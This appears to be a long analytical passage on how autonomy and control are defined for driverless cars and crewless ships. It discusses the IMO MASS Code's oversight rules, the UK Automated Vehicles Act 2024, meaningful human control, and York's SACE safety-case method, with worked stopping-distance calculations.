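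The range test depends on which states an assessor considers. If the only states are "moving" and "stopped", someone standing in front of the car can produce both, by staying there or stepping aside. But he can't choose the car's speed or direction, so he has very little control over its motion as a whole. A claim about range therefore needs to specify a task, just as a claim about autonomy does on the fourth view.

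Under the authority test, the forger only influences the ship, because a ship has no duty to obey a forged signal. That result may suit a court deciding who gave the orders, but it is a poor one for a safety assessor, because the forger can bring the ship to a place he chooses while the ship keeps all its formal authority.

IMO seems to base control on both purpose and something like authority. A vessel traffic service acts on purpose when it tells a ship to wait, so IMO's definition of control appears to cover it. But IMO treats the service as a third party, not one of the ship's operators. IMO's code also uses the word "agent" for a human or software "responsible for performing or supervising control actions". The forger has no such responsibility, even if he steers the ship effectively.

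An advantage of the refusal test is that engineers can carry it out, by ordering a simulated ship to steer onto the rocks and checking whether it refuses. But a machine can refuse an input only if it detects that the input may be wrong, and a ship that relies on satellites alone has nothing to check the false position against.

The test also misses a kind of coercion. The car can refuse to stop when stopping would be unsafe, for example by steering round a pedestrian when a lorry is close behind. But stopping is usually the safe choice, and someone who steps out to stop the car relies on it having no good reason to refuse.

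### People who exploit cautious cars

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to predict that pedestrians will exploit driverless cars in this way. An editorial, *Dear Reader*, says the article first appeared in October 2016 and quotes Millard-Ball as saying that "pedestrians are much better at playing chicken than computers". In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses.

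The article *driving change*, from UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball worked, describes two versions of his model. The pedestrian gave way to a conventional car but successfully claimed the right to cross in front of a self-driving one. This was because the pedestrian knew that the self-driving car would follow the law and wouldn't be drunk or distracted.

A simple calculation, with figures invented for illustration, shows why this could happen. Let b be the benefit of crossing at once, c the cost of a collision to the pedestrian, and p the probability that the car fails to stop. If waiting has a value of 0, stepping out is better when

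(1 − p)b − pc > 0

which is the same as

p < b/(b + c)

Suppose a collision is 10,000 times as bad for a pedestrian as crossing without waiting is good. Stepping out then makes sense only if the car would fail to stop less than about once in 10,000 times. The pedestrian should therefore wait if human drivers fail once in 1,000 times, but step out if driverless cars fail once in a million.

The argument depends on pedestrians being able to identify driverless cars. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports that Millard-Ball recognised this, and that uncertainty may make people wait while driverless cars share the road with human-driven ones. With the figures above, a pedestrian who couldn't tell them apart should keep waiting until about 90% of cars were driverless. A driverless taxi with a laser scanner on its roof and its company's name on the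 door removes most of that uncertainty.

According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball thought driverless cars might encourage neighbourhoods designed around pedestrians, but that slow progress through city traffic might put people off using the cars.

His model shows that people can gain by stepping out, but not how many do. UC Santa Cruz noted that he hadn't tested the theory himself. A field study could compare how often people step out in front of driverless taxis and human-driven cars at the same crossings. It would need a way to tell deliberate obstruction from inattention, such as checking whether the person looked at the car first.

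Dennett's account of self-control suggests why driverless cars are vulnerable when everyone knows that they will stop. He quotes Sam Harris's remark that "a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings", and says that loving them includes protecting them from anyone who would make you their puppet. People do this by keeping their thinking private, but these cars can't keep their plan to stop private.

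Dennett doesn't think autonomy requires absolute unpredictability, and unpredictability would be dangerous in a car. A car that occasionally didn't stop when someone stepped in front of it would be harder to exploit, but it would also kill people. It would be safer to keep the car predictable and reduce what people gain by stepping in front of it, perhaps with a fine for deliberate obstruction.

### Control by another machine

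IMO's definition of an agent allows software to exercise control. IMO requires only "specified objectives" and doesn't say who must specify them, so the objectives a company gives its scheduler should meet the purpose test, even though the scheduler doesn't want anything.

York's definition excludes only human control, which makes the scheduler harder to classify. Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve that goal. If a taxi company tells its scheduler to keep waiting times under five minutes, the company is the entity, and the scheduler and cars are its system. The scheduler's control over the cars is then indirect human control, which York's definition would exclude.

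The scheduler, rather than anyone at the company, chooses each car's speed, a decision a human driver would once have made. The fleet can therefore be autonomous from people in choosing speeds, although no car in it is autonomous from the scheduler. An assessor who examined only one car would miss the software that makes these decisions.

Someone can set off a chain of effects without controlling anything in it. In a platoon, several lorries drive close together, and the ones behind copy the leader's braking by radio. If a pedestrian accidentally steps out in front of the leader, the whole platoon brakes. The pedestrian has caused every lorry to brake but controls none of them, even though the leader controls the lorries behind it.

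In a platoon, the power to refuse a command can also be dangerous if used at the wrong moment. If a following lorry spends a second checking whether the leader's command is sensible, it may hit the lorry in front. It would be better to refuse earlier, for example by leaving a longer gap when the leader's messages become unreliable.

### Degrees of control

The tests give yes-or-no answers, but control may be a matter of degree. Kearns, a philosopher at Florida State University, proposes three dimensions of control. Effectiveness is how reliably someone produces the result they want, fineness is how precisely they can adjust it, and extent is how many aspects of the thing being controlled they can determine.

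The table rates the six purposeful cases on these dimensions, under the same assumptions as before. The ratings are rough judgements and not measurements.

| Outside party | Effectiveness | Fineness | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian who wants to stop the car | High | Low, since the choice is stop or go | Movement at one crossing |
| Police officer | High | Moderate, since the choices include turning | Movement through one junction |
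| Vessel traffic service | High | Moderate | Timing and route in one area |
| Remote adviser | Moderate, since the car may choose another path | High | One detour |
| Scheduling software | High | High | Speed throughout the day |
| Forger | High until the ship checks its position another way | High | The ship's route |

The ratings distinguish between cases that get the same yes-or-no answer. On the range test, both the pedestrian and the forger have some control, but the pedestrian can only delay a car at one crossing, while the forger can direct a ship along a route. An assessor therefore has good reason to demand stronger evidence of protection against the forger.

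Some of these dimensions can be put into numbers. If the car always complies, a pedestrian who can choose between stop and go has 1 bit of control over it, and a scheduler that can choose among 32 speeds has 5 bits. But a pedestrian can also stop the car by accident, so counting bits measures influence as much as control. Kearns leaves open how to measure degrees of control.

Chin and colleagues also reject a yes-or-no notion of control, which they define as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. If the light is about to turn red anyway, a pedestrian who steps out to stop the car gains no control over whether it stops.

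They add that someone can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. A passenger whose taxi stops for several pedestrians loses control over how long the journey takes, but still reaches the station. If the delays make her miss her train, she has also lost control over the goal she cares about.

Watson and Brezovec (2025), whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, argue that outsiders can only "perturb" a complex system, not control it, because the system responds according to its own logic. If that applied to cars and ships, all seven cases would count as influence, and York's definition would exclude nothing.

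Chin and colleagues reply that the alternatives Watson and Brezovec recommend, such as observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, are very close to control. The forger, for example, learns how the ship finds its position and changes the signals it receives, and the ship's own software then takes it where he wants.

A safety case can treat control as a matter of degree, by requiring more evidence about the parties that can change a machine's behaviour most reliably, precisely and widely. A statute usually needs a line between influence and control, because a vehicle either satisfies the self-driving test in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* or doesn't. The authority test offers the clearest line, since lawyers can look up who has a duty to obey whom. But anyone who uses it to decide which outside inputs a safety case must cover has to add hostile inputs separately, because someone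 sending forged inputs can steer a ship without authority over it.

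## Whether human oversight takes autonomy away

A statute or code has to classify a crewless ship even if its operator watches from shore for the whole voyage and never intervenes. York's definition leaves it unclear whether such a ship is autonomous, because "free from human control" could mean that nobody is controlling the machine or that nobody is able to. The MASS Code (IMO, 2026) raises the same problem, since it defines "autonomous" by the absence of human intervention but lists human oversight and control among its objectives.

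### What the MASS Code requires

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies to cargo ships. It isn't mandatory, so its rules use "should", and governments can try it out before it binds them. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a mandatory version should follow by July 2030 and enter into force in January 2032.

The Code applies the word "autonomous" to processes and equipment, not to whole ships. A process is autonomous if its makers have designed and verified it to "determine control action(s) without human intervention" under specified conditions. A control action can be acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying one out. Radar software that works out which vessels are on a collision course can therefore be autonomous in its analysis, even if a person decides how to respond. The press announcement uses the word more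 loosely, to describe the ship itself.

The definition of a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is weaker. The ship must be able to operate independently of human interaction only "to a varying degree". Under another clause, "MASS" means any ship to which the Code applies, which can include a remotely operated one. A ship that someone steers from an office for the whole voyage, with no software making decisions, could therefore count as a MASS.

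The main rules on oversight apply to both kinds of ship:

- The people who manage the ship's operation, on board or ashore, should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it, and intervene or override it if required.
- They should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions.
- Exactly one human master should be responsible for the ship at any time and have the means to intervene. The master can be ashore unless there are people on board.
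- The override for the navigation system should be simple, independent of that system, and able to give the operator control immediately.

### The charge of contradiction

In June 2026 Shani Friedman, a specialist in the law of the sea, argued in an analysis for the NUS Centre for International Law that these requirements seem to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship. She worked from an advanced draft of the Code because the final text wasn't yet public. She questioned whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice under the Code. In her view, the draft's rule about taking over functions acknowledged the contradiction but didn't explain it.

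The adopted text of the Code uses "interaction" to define a MASS and "intervention" to define an autonomous process. In the definition of a MASS, the words "to a varying degree" allow almost any amount of human interaction. The definition of an autonomous process excludes only intervention, and someone who could intervene hasn't yet done so. Reading a screen or acknowledging an alert is arguably an interaction with the ship, so Friedman's argument would be hard to answer if an autonomous process had to be free of human interaction. When a junior officer steers and the captain stands on the bridge without taking the wheel, the officer has steered the ship, even though the captain could have taken over at any moment.

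One way to apply this distinction is to ask what the ship would do if the operator fell asleep. Suppose the software plans a turn to avoid another vessel and shows it to her for 30 seconds. One ship turns unless she objects, while another turns only if she agrees. If she is asleep, the first ship still turns and the second continues towards the other vessel. Only the first ship's software determines the turn without human intervention. This remains true when she is awake and agrees with every plan, even though both ships then follow the same track.

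The Code includes both arrangements. It lists voyage planning among the functions that could be autonomous, but the navigation system can't use or modify a voyage plan until the master has approved it and verified that it is correct. The rules on avoiding collisions contain no such step, but decisions should be timely and within safe operating limits. The ship in the strait can therefore turn, pass behind the other vessel and return to its route without anyone's approval, provided it stays within predefined limits for deviation. If it needs to depart from the voyage plan, it should alert the master.

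Friedman is therefore right about the choice of a voyage plan, because software can draft the plan autonomously but only a human can adopt it. Her objection fails for the turn in the strait, though it would hold there too if a government required operators to check every decision before the ship acted on it. Under the Code, operators should be able to "verify system-initiated decisions, as appropriate", but that wording also allows them to check during or after the action.

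The Code refers to "direct or supervisory control", so it treats supervision as a kind of control, and it would be a mistake to defend the Code by saying that oversight isn't control. Its definition of "autonomous" is consistent with this only because it excludes intervention and doesn't mention control. York's definition excludes control. A ship under supervisory control can therefore be autonomous in IMO's sense without clearly being autonomous in York's.

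Friedman also asks whether software can run a remote operations centre without people. If it can, she says, humans are no longer at the core of the operation, and if it can't, the ship might not count as autonomous. The adopted text doesn't fully resolve this question. It defines remote operation as operation from outside the ship, without specifying by whom, and allows functions to be allocated to human or software agents on board or elsewhere. A computer ashore could apparently steer the ship, as long as a human master remained responsible. But this arrangement seems to be both "autonomous" and "remotely-operated", which the Code treats as alternatives.

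Her concern about minimum crews is easier to resolve. She took the draft to require some personnel on board, but under the adopted text, remote operators can fill the required posts, so a ship can sail with nobody on it.

She also sees a possible legal advantage in keeping people involved. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea treats pollution as something humans do, so she wonders whether a spill caused by software alone would count as pollution. This legal argument seems a weaker reason for oversight than safety, since people would still have loaded the oil and sent the ship to sea.

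### Power that nobody uses

In Sanchis's example, a province isn't autonomous if the capital can overrule its parliament. By that standard, an operator with an override takes away the ship's autonomy even if she never uses it, so the distinction between intervening and being able to intervene makes no difference.

But the comparison with a province is imperfect. Provincial politicians may drop a bill because they expect the capital to overrule it, so the capital's power can affect the law even when no one uses it. Ordinary collision avoidance software, however, calculates the same turn whether or not a person is supervising it.

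Software that learns from its operators is more like the provincial parliament. If engineers train it to reduce overrides, it might learn to turn earlier and more widely than necessary because operators get nervous when ships pass close together. The operators would then affect turns in which they never intervene. The software would still determine those turns without human intervention, so it would remain autonomous under the Code. On the fourth view, though, it would be less autonomous from the operators in choosing how widely to turn. An assessor could check for this by finding out whether the training data includes records of past overrides.

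### Supervision as the normal case

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, claims that human operators supervise all autonomous systems at some level. The board defines autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. It describes a continuum from complete human control of every decision to the delegation of many functions to a computer, though even then people keep supervision or oversight, if only at a high level.

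This is circular as an argument that oversight is compatible with autonomy, because it assumes that the supervised machines count as autonomous, which is the point in dispute. The board also had a practical reason to stress supervision. It thought the word "autonomy" made some military leaders picture computers taking uncontrolled action, and that this was slowing the adoption of useful technology.

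The board makes a better case against giving a whole vehicle one "level of autonomy". It points out that a system can be at more than one level at once, because a person may have to make some decisions while the computer makes others, and that this division can change during a mission. It recommends that designers record which functions belong to the human and which to the computer in each phase. The MASS Code similarly calls for a description of which functions are autonomous and who supervises them, and it allows the mode of operation to change between phases of a voyage.

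The Defense Science Board also distinguishes between a vehicle's operator, a team's leader and the mission's commander, who may each supervise something different. At sea, a master who approves the voyage plan supervises where the ship goes, while an operator who watches the ship turn supervises how it avoids another vessel. A ship can have close oversight of its route and very little of its collision avoidance, or the reverse.

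Ship engineers use the term "constrained autonomy" for systems that make their own decisions within programmable limits controlled by people. For example, a ship might choose its own turns within two nautical miles of its planned track, but need an operator's approval before going further.

The width of the boundary matters more than its existence. If the limit were zero, the software could only follow the line. An assessor could estimate how much freedom the software has by simulating 100 encounters and counting those it can resolve without reaching the limit. If it resolves 98, the operator has to decide what to do in the other two. If it resolves 40, calling the function autonomous would be technically correct within its limits but unhelpful to whoever decides how many operators to hire.

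### Control through human reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that engineers can and should combine high autonomy with human control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select their own targets, but they intend their account to apply to self-driving cars as well. It has two necessary conditions:

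- **Tracking.** The system should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** It should always be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

Neither condition requires anyone to operate the machine. The idea comes from a theory of free will which holds that people can be responsible for their actions, even though those actions have causes, if they have the right kind of rational control over them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to actions that people carry out through machines. If a driverless car stops for a pedestrian because its designers wanted it to protect people, it is responding to the designers' reasons, even though none of them knows the pedestrian is there.

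They also deny that putting a person "in the loop" is enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but has too little information to control it. A person may also be able to influence one part of a process but not a more important part. Suppose an operator can override a ship's steering, but the software removes small objects from her display as clutter. If one of those objects is a life raft, she won't know she should override the steering.

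On this account, if York's "free from human control" meant free from meaningful human control, a driverless car would become less autonomous the more reliably it responded to its designers' reasons. York can't intend that, since its purpose is to help people make autonomous machines safe. The definition makes more sense if "human control" means making the decision, either at the time or in advance, as the kettle's designer did.

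The tracking condition is hard to test because someone must first decide whose reasons the car should respond to. A passenger may want to hurry, a taxi company may want to save electricity, and residents may want cars to go slowly past a school. The two conditions also concern responsibility more than accident rates. A company could accept full responsibility for a car that recognises every pedestrian but has poor brakes.

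People who want meaningful human control over weapons disagree about when a human has to decide. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that some demand a decision shortly before each attack, while others think that following NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks is enough. The MASS Code's approach to ships falls between these positions, since a human decides on the voyage plan and can override everything after it.

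### A law under which watching ends autonomy

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, by contrast, a car stops travelling autonomously once someone monitors it with a view to immediate intervention, even if that person does nothing. If the same wording applied to ships, the operator ashore would prevent the ship in the strait from travelling autonomously, although the MASS Code requires somebody to be ready to do what she does.

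The Act counts only monitoring that is done with a view to immediate intervention. An engineer who looks at a car's camera pictures to improve a map doesn't intend to intervene. A remote assistant who waits for the car to request help isn't monitoring it in the meantime, and the car has already stopped by the time she advises it about roadworks. Someone who watches live pictures with a finger on an emergency stop button does count, because the job is to intervene immediately when necessary.

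The Act's wording is stricter for a good reason, which is that the self-driving test also covers safety. If the Act allowed watchers, a company could cite a good safety record that it owed to people who kept rescuing its cars. The Act excludes such watchers, so the company has to show that the equipment keeps the car safe without them. Simply removing its watchers is therefore not enough to pass the test.

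The Code is based on the assumption that operating without any human interaction "has limitations", and it requires someone to be ready when the software reaches them. On the road, "autonomously" means that nobody needs to be ready to intervene, whereas at sea "autonomous" describes functions that a qualified person must be prepared to take over. An engineer who moved from one industry to the other and assumed the word meant the same thing could make a serious mistake.

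The table shows how both texts apply to four arrangements, assuming that any override works. The last column treats the machine as a car.

| Arrangement | Is the steering decision autonomous under the MASS Code? | Does it meet the Code's oversight rules? | Does the machine travel autonomously under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator watches, ready to take over, and does nothing | Yes | Yes | No |
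| An operator has to approve each turn | No | Yes | No |
| Nobody watches, but an operator answers calls for help | Yes, until she decides something | Doubtful, since she should always be prepared to take over | Yes |
| Nobody is able to intervene | Yes | No | Yes |

Similar distinctions appear in work on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as researching a topic online. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement. That involvement can range from direct control to light supervision. The user can be a person or another AI, so an agent that must consult another program has less autonomy even if no human is involved. At the paper's five levels, the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver deals with obstacles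 and consequential actions, while an observer, at the highest level, can only read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch. An agent can therefore be fully autonomous even if the user has an unused power to stop it, as in the MASS Code. The paper also proposes measuring an agent's level by running it without help, then increasing the user's involvement step by step until the agent succeeds often enough. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomy more simply as the degree to which an agent can decide on and execute actions independently. It adds that approval checkpoints can control this degree, so a required approval again counts against autonomy.

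### Whether the operator could really take over

The power to override is useful only if the operator can use it in time. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, doubt that this is realistic on highly autonomous warships. When the software calls an operator at short notice, the situation is probably complex, since the software couldn't handle it. She may not have followed events up to that point, and she is out of practice because the software normally does the job. More reliable software makes the last problem worse because it gives her less practice, but software that often needs help saves her little work.

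Frizell and Weir advise designers to avoid, if possible, having a person stand by while the automation has control. They argue from existing knowledge of human performance and report no experiment of their own. Their main concern is battle damage, which can force a sudden handover. Their advice may be too strict for a cargo ship that hands over to an operator before every harbour, because the operator can be given plenty of notice.

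They also say that the driver has to monitor the automation at SAE International's Level 3. Under the standard, a Level 3 driver doesn't have to monitor it but must take over when asked, while a Level 2 driver has to supervise constantly. Their point that people are bad at monitoring is therefore an argument against Level 2, which they prefer, though their point about sudden handovers still applies to Level 3.

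The MASS Code addresses part of this problem by stating that operators should have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation before they assume responsibility, and that their duties should help them stay attentive. But although the override has to transfer control immediately, it can't make the operator understand the situation immediately.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose two ships approach each other at a combined speed of 30 knots, or half a nautical mile per minute. If the software requests help when they are three nautical miles apart, the operator has six minutes. If she needs three minutes to understand the situation and the ship needs two to turn clear, she has one minute to spare. If the software requests help at two nautical miles, she has four minutes, one fewer than she needs.

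A remote person has far less time to intervene in a car than on a ship. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres per second, so it would reach a pedestrian 20 metres ahead in less than a second and a half. The car has to avoid that pedestrian without help from a person in a distant office. At sea a person often has time to take over, but on the road the equipment usually has to cope alone until the car has stopped, which may partly explain why the Act and the Code treat oversight so differently.

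Time also runs short when one operator looks after several ships. The Code gives the example of a remote operations centre with approval to control one ship, and says that adding a second may require a review of the assumptions behind that approval. Suppose each ship needs an operator's full attention 2% of the time, at moments unrelated to the needs of the others. With two ships, both need her at once 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time, or about 35 seconds a day. With ten ships, the proportion of the time when at least two need her is

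1 − 0.98¹⁰ − 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ ≈ 1.6%

which is about 23 minutes a day. Five times as many ships produce about 40 times as much conflict for her attention.

The real figure could be much worse, because a storm or a failed communications satellite can affect all ten ships at once. IMO recommends that abnormal conditions involving more than one ship count as alarms, and that an operator's station be able to pass a ship's alerts to another station. Passing them on helps only if someone there is free, so a centre staffed for an average day may have nobody available to take over most of its ships in a storm.

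## What the definition changes in the safety case for a road vehicle

The car at the crossing has no time to wait for a distant office to give instructions about the pedestrian, so its safety case has to show that it can stop by itself. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander et al., 2026) describes the University of York's method for building such a case. The method has eight stages, and the current version of the guidance (1.1, July 2026) mainly revises the last one.

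SACE covers machines that take decisions "free from direct human control". The word "direct", which York's glossary lacks, means that SACE also covers a car that people control only indirectly, for example through scheduling software.

Other road users matter to both branches of the safety argument: that the car is safe enough in the setting its engineers planned for, and that it stays safe enough if it ends up outside that setting.

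### Other road users in the eight stages

In Stage 1, the engineers describe the operating context. They list what the car does by itself, define its operational domain model (York's broader term for an ODD) and write out the scenarios that could arise there. Using a shuttle bus as an example, Hawkins and colleagues warn that a single entry for "people" in the domain model could hide differences between adults and children that affect safety. A child at the crossing is harder to see behind a parked car than an adult and more likely to run. The model also has to include people who play no part in the journey, such as the pedestrian with the phone. Nobody can list every scenario on a town street, so the engineers compare their list with records of what cars have encountered in service.

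In Stage 2, the engineers look for hazardous scenarios, each of which combines what the car is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it takes. At the crossing, for example, the car approaches on green, a pedestrian steps off the kerb and the car keeps its speed. The engineers find these scenarios by comparing what is there with what the software has registered, as in this table.

| Pedestrian in the road | Software registers a pedestrian | Car's decision | Outcome |
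|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Brakes | Safe if the driver behind also stops |
| Yes | Yes | Keeps its speed | Collision with the pedestrian |
| Yes | No | Keeps its speed | Collision with the pedestrian |
| No | Yes | Brakes | Possible rear-end collision |
| No | No | Keeps its speed | Safe |

The fourth row involves the driver behind, who doesn't expect a car to stop when there is nobody to stop for. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example, in which a car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there.

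The second and third rows describe the same hazardous scenario with different causes, because SACE does not include the software's misunderstanding of its surroundings in the scenario. SACE also treats identifying an object as understanding and only the choice of speed or course as a decision, whereas York's glossary counts telling a person from a lamp-post as a decision. Two engineers could follow these different usages and still record the same collision.

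Stage 3 sets out the safe operating concept, which specifies how the whole car must behave to keep the risk from these scenarios acceptable. For example, the car might be required to stop before reaching a pedestrian who steps into its path. No car can always do that, so the engineers have to make an assumption about how close to the car people will step out. With a response time of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², a car needs about 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 13 metres from 30 km/h. If parked vans could hide someone 15 metres ahead, the car has to drive at the lower speed.

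The concept also needs a definition of "sufficiently safe", which SACE leaves to others. Hawkins and colleagues report that the UK Law Commission offered the public three standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful driver
- as safe as a human driver who doesn't cause at-fault accidents
- safer than the average human driver

None won a majority. Under the second, a collision that another driver caused might not count against the car at all.

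Stages 4 to 6 deal mostly with the car's own parts. In stage 4, the engineers divide each requirement among those parts and justify that the smaller requirements preserve its intent. If the cameras' requirement covered only adults, every part could meet its requirement and the car could still hit a child. In stage 5, the engineers examine the design, including its backups. A second camera of the same model adds little, because low sun can blind both.

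In Stage 6, engineers look for failures that the design itself makes possible. They go through the parts with prompts such as "less" (the software detects fewer objects than are present) and "other than" (it puts an object in the wrong class). Another prompt, "erroneous but credible", would cover a false satellite position, although SACE has no stage devoted to attackers.

Stage 7 covers operation outside the intended context. Other people can force a car out of that context, as when an accident closes lanes and traffic has to leave the motorway for a minor road that the car can't handle. The car has to recognise the boundary, sometimes from indirect signs. In one of SACE's examples, a car treats the fastest setting of its automatic wipers as a sign of too much rain. This is acceptable because that setting comes on before the rain reaches the real limit.

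The car then needs a strategy that minimises risk to its passengers and everyone around it. Handing over to a person is often a poor strategy. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that a driver took around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. A car at 50 km/h travels nearly 500 metres in that time. They add that it is even harder to give a remote operator the necessary information in time.

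In stage 8 the engineers verify that the car meets its requirements, through testing, mathematical proof or both. Simulation lets them test dangerous encounters safely. A proof covers every case in the model, but if the model assumes that pedestrians never run, a proof that the car never hits a pedestrian doesn't show that it will avoid one who is running.

### How an assumption about another driver changes the gap

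One of SACE's sample requirements is that a car keep enough distance to react if the vehicle in front suddenly brakes. For the calculation, Hawkins and colleagues point to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS makes the car behind responsible for keeping a safe distance, which *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives in a form equivalent to

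d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at a until it responds, and then brakes at only b_min. The front car brakes as hard as b_max. (The 2020 paper describes a as the front car's acceleration, but its formula applies a to the rear car.)

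Suppose that both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 + 0.375 metres before it responds. By then it is travelling at 21.5 m/s, so it needs another 21.5²/8 ≈ 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The gap must therefore be

10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43.2 metres

If the engineers assume that the car ahead will brake at no more than 6 m/s², it takes 33.3 metres to stop, and the required gap falls by 8.3 metres to about 34.8 metres. This reduction comes entirely from an assumption about another driver, since the rear car and the road have not changed.

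If the assumption is wrong and the driver ahead brakes at 8 m/s², in the worst case the rear car is still moving at about 8.2 m/s (29 km/h) when it hits the stationary car. A more cautious assumption of 10 m/s² would lengthen the gap to 48.2 metres, but that would give other drivers more room to cut in.

Other outside influences can change the gap by even more. The table varies one value at a time.

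| Change | Possible reason | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 43.2 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | Assumption about another driver | 34.8 m |
| Rear car can count on only 3 m/s² | Wet tarmac | 62.4 m |
| Rear car takes 1 s to respond | A message has to cross a network first | 62.6 m |

The last row is a good reason to keep emergency braking on board the car. The formula works the same way whether or not anyone calls the car autonomous.

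### Standards for hazards that come from outside

Choosing between 6 and 8 m/s² requires assumptions about what other drivers may reasonably do. Standard 2846 from IEEE (2022), an engineering association, sets a minimum list of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, for developers to use in their safety models. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the assumptions concern how road users move, including pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles with human or automated drivers. The aim is to make the car safer without restricting its behaviour unnecessarily.

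A companion document from IEEE (2024) describes ways to choose values, update them as a situation develops and check the choice. For example, a lower braking limit might be justified if the vehicle ahead turns out to be a heavily loaded lorry. The 2022 standard remains active, and IEEE lists an amendment, 2846a-2025, as an approved draft.

The assumptions concern movement, so the same ones apply to a pedestrian who steps out by accident and one who steps out to stop the car, as long as both move alike. They are enough to calculate a stopping distance, but not to predict how often people will exploit a cautious car. The standard also leaves out errors in perception and prediction. For example, the gap calculation gives the wrong distance if the software misjudges the front car's speed.

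ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers most such errors. It deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. A camera may work as its makers specified and still fail to pick out a pedestrian against low sun. The cause may be the specification or how well the equipment performs. The 2022 edition is still the published one, and the second edition that will replace it was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

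According to ISO, the draft covers remote operation, remote assistance and back-office messages that can affect the vehicle's decisions, wherever these could create a hazard. It excludes cybersecurity threats, the electronic faults that the ISO 26262 series covers, and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

These exclusions divide hazards by cause, but different causes can have the same effect. The software might misread a speed sign because the paint has faded or because a hacker has tampered with the camera's images. ISO 21448 covers the faded paint but not the tampering, although the car drives too fast in both cases. A safety case based only on ISO 21448 and IEEE 2846 would therefore need a separate argument about attacks.

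### The same car under four definitions

Suppose four assessors examine the car, each starting with a different view of autonomy and no other guidance. The table shows which hazards each assessor would probably think of.

| Hazard | Free from human control | Independent of everything outside | Sets its own goals | Autonomous from someone, for some task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driver ahead brakes hard | Yes | Only if the assessor doubts the independence | No | Yes, if the list includes other drivers |
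| A remote assistant approves an unsafe path | Easy to miss | Yes | No | Yes, if the list includes her |
| The radio network fails | Easy to miss | Yes | No | Yes, if the list includes the network company |
| Someone forges satellite signals | Unclear | Yes | No | Only if somebody thinks of the forger |
| Software extends its own operating limits | Yes | Easy to miss | Yes | Yes, if the list includes the people who set the limits |

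York's definition leads the first assessor to examine the car's own decisions and the people and vehicles that influence them. The assessor may then leave the remote office staff out of the analysis. It is unclear how to treat the forger, because the definition doesn't establish whether he controls the car or only influences it.

An assessor who defines autonomy as independence, and tests whether the car is independent, will ask what it depends on and find the network, the map supplier and the remote office. If she instead assumes the car is independent, she may overlook these, as well as the influence of the driver ahead.

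The third view is useful mainly for the hazard in the last row. An assessor who relied on it might wrongly conclude that guidance for autonomous vehicles doesn't apply to a car with fixed goals and limits.

Under the fourth view, the assessor must list each outside party and each task, which makes it the best starting point for a hazard analysis. But the quality of the list depends on the people who compile it. Separate entries can also hide a common cause of failure. If the car gets both map updates and remote help through one mobile network, a single fault can remove both.

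### Who answers for the decision

The definition also affects who may be responsible when the car decides wrongly. If autonomy means freedom from human control, nobody was deciding at the moment of the collision, so responsibility may fall on the company that gave the decision to the machine. Under the second definition, it may also fall on the suppliers of links and maps. Under the third, it may fall on whoever set the car's goals and limits. Under the fourth, it can be divided by task, so that the remote assistant's employer answers for the path she approved and the car's maker for how the car steered along it.

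None of this allocates legal liability. The safety case needs a different distinction, between the people who bear the risk and the people who judge whether it is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues point out that passengers and other road users bear the risk from an autonomous car, while the engineers who build it make the judgement. A pedestrian at a crossing, for example, never agreed to any value for the car's response time. SACE therefore requires the engineers to document and communicate their basis for accepting the risk.

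RSS assigns responsibility without defining autonomy. When two cars are too close, its rules prescribe a proper response, and whoever fails to respond that way is to blame if they collide. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal study of RSS, treats responsibility as shared when the cars are driving towards each other in the same lane.

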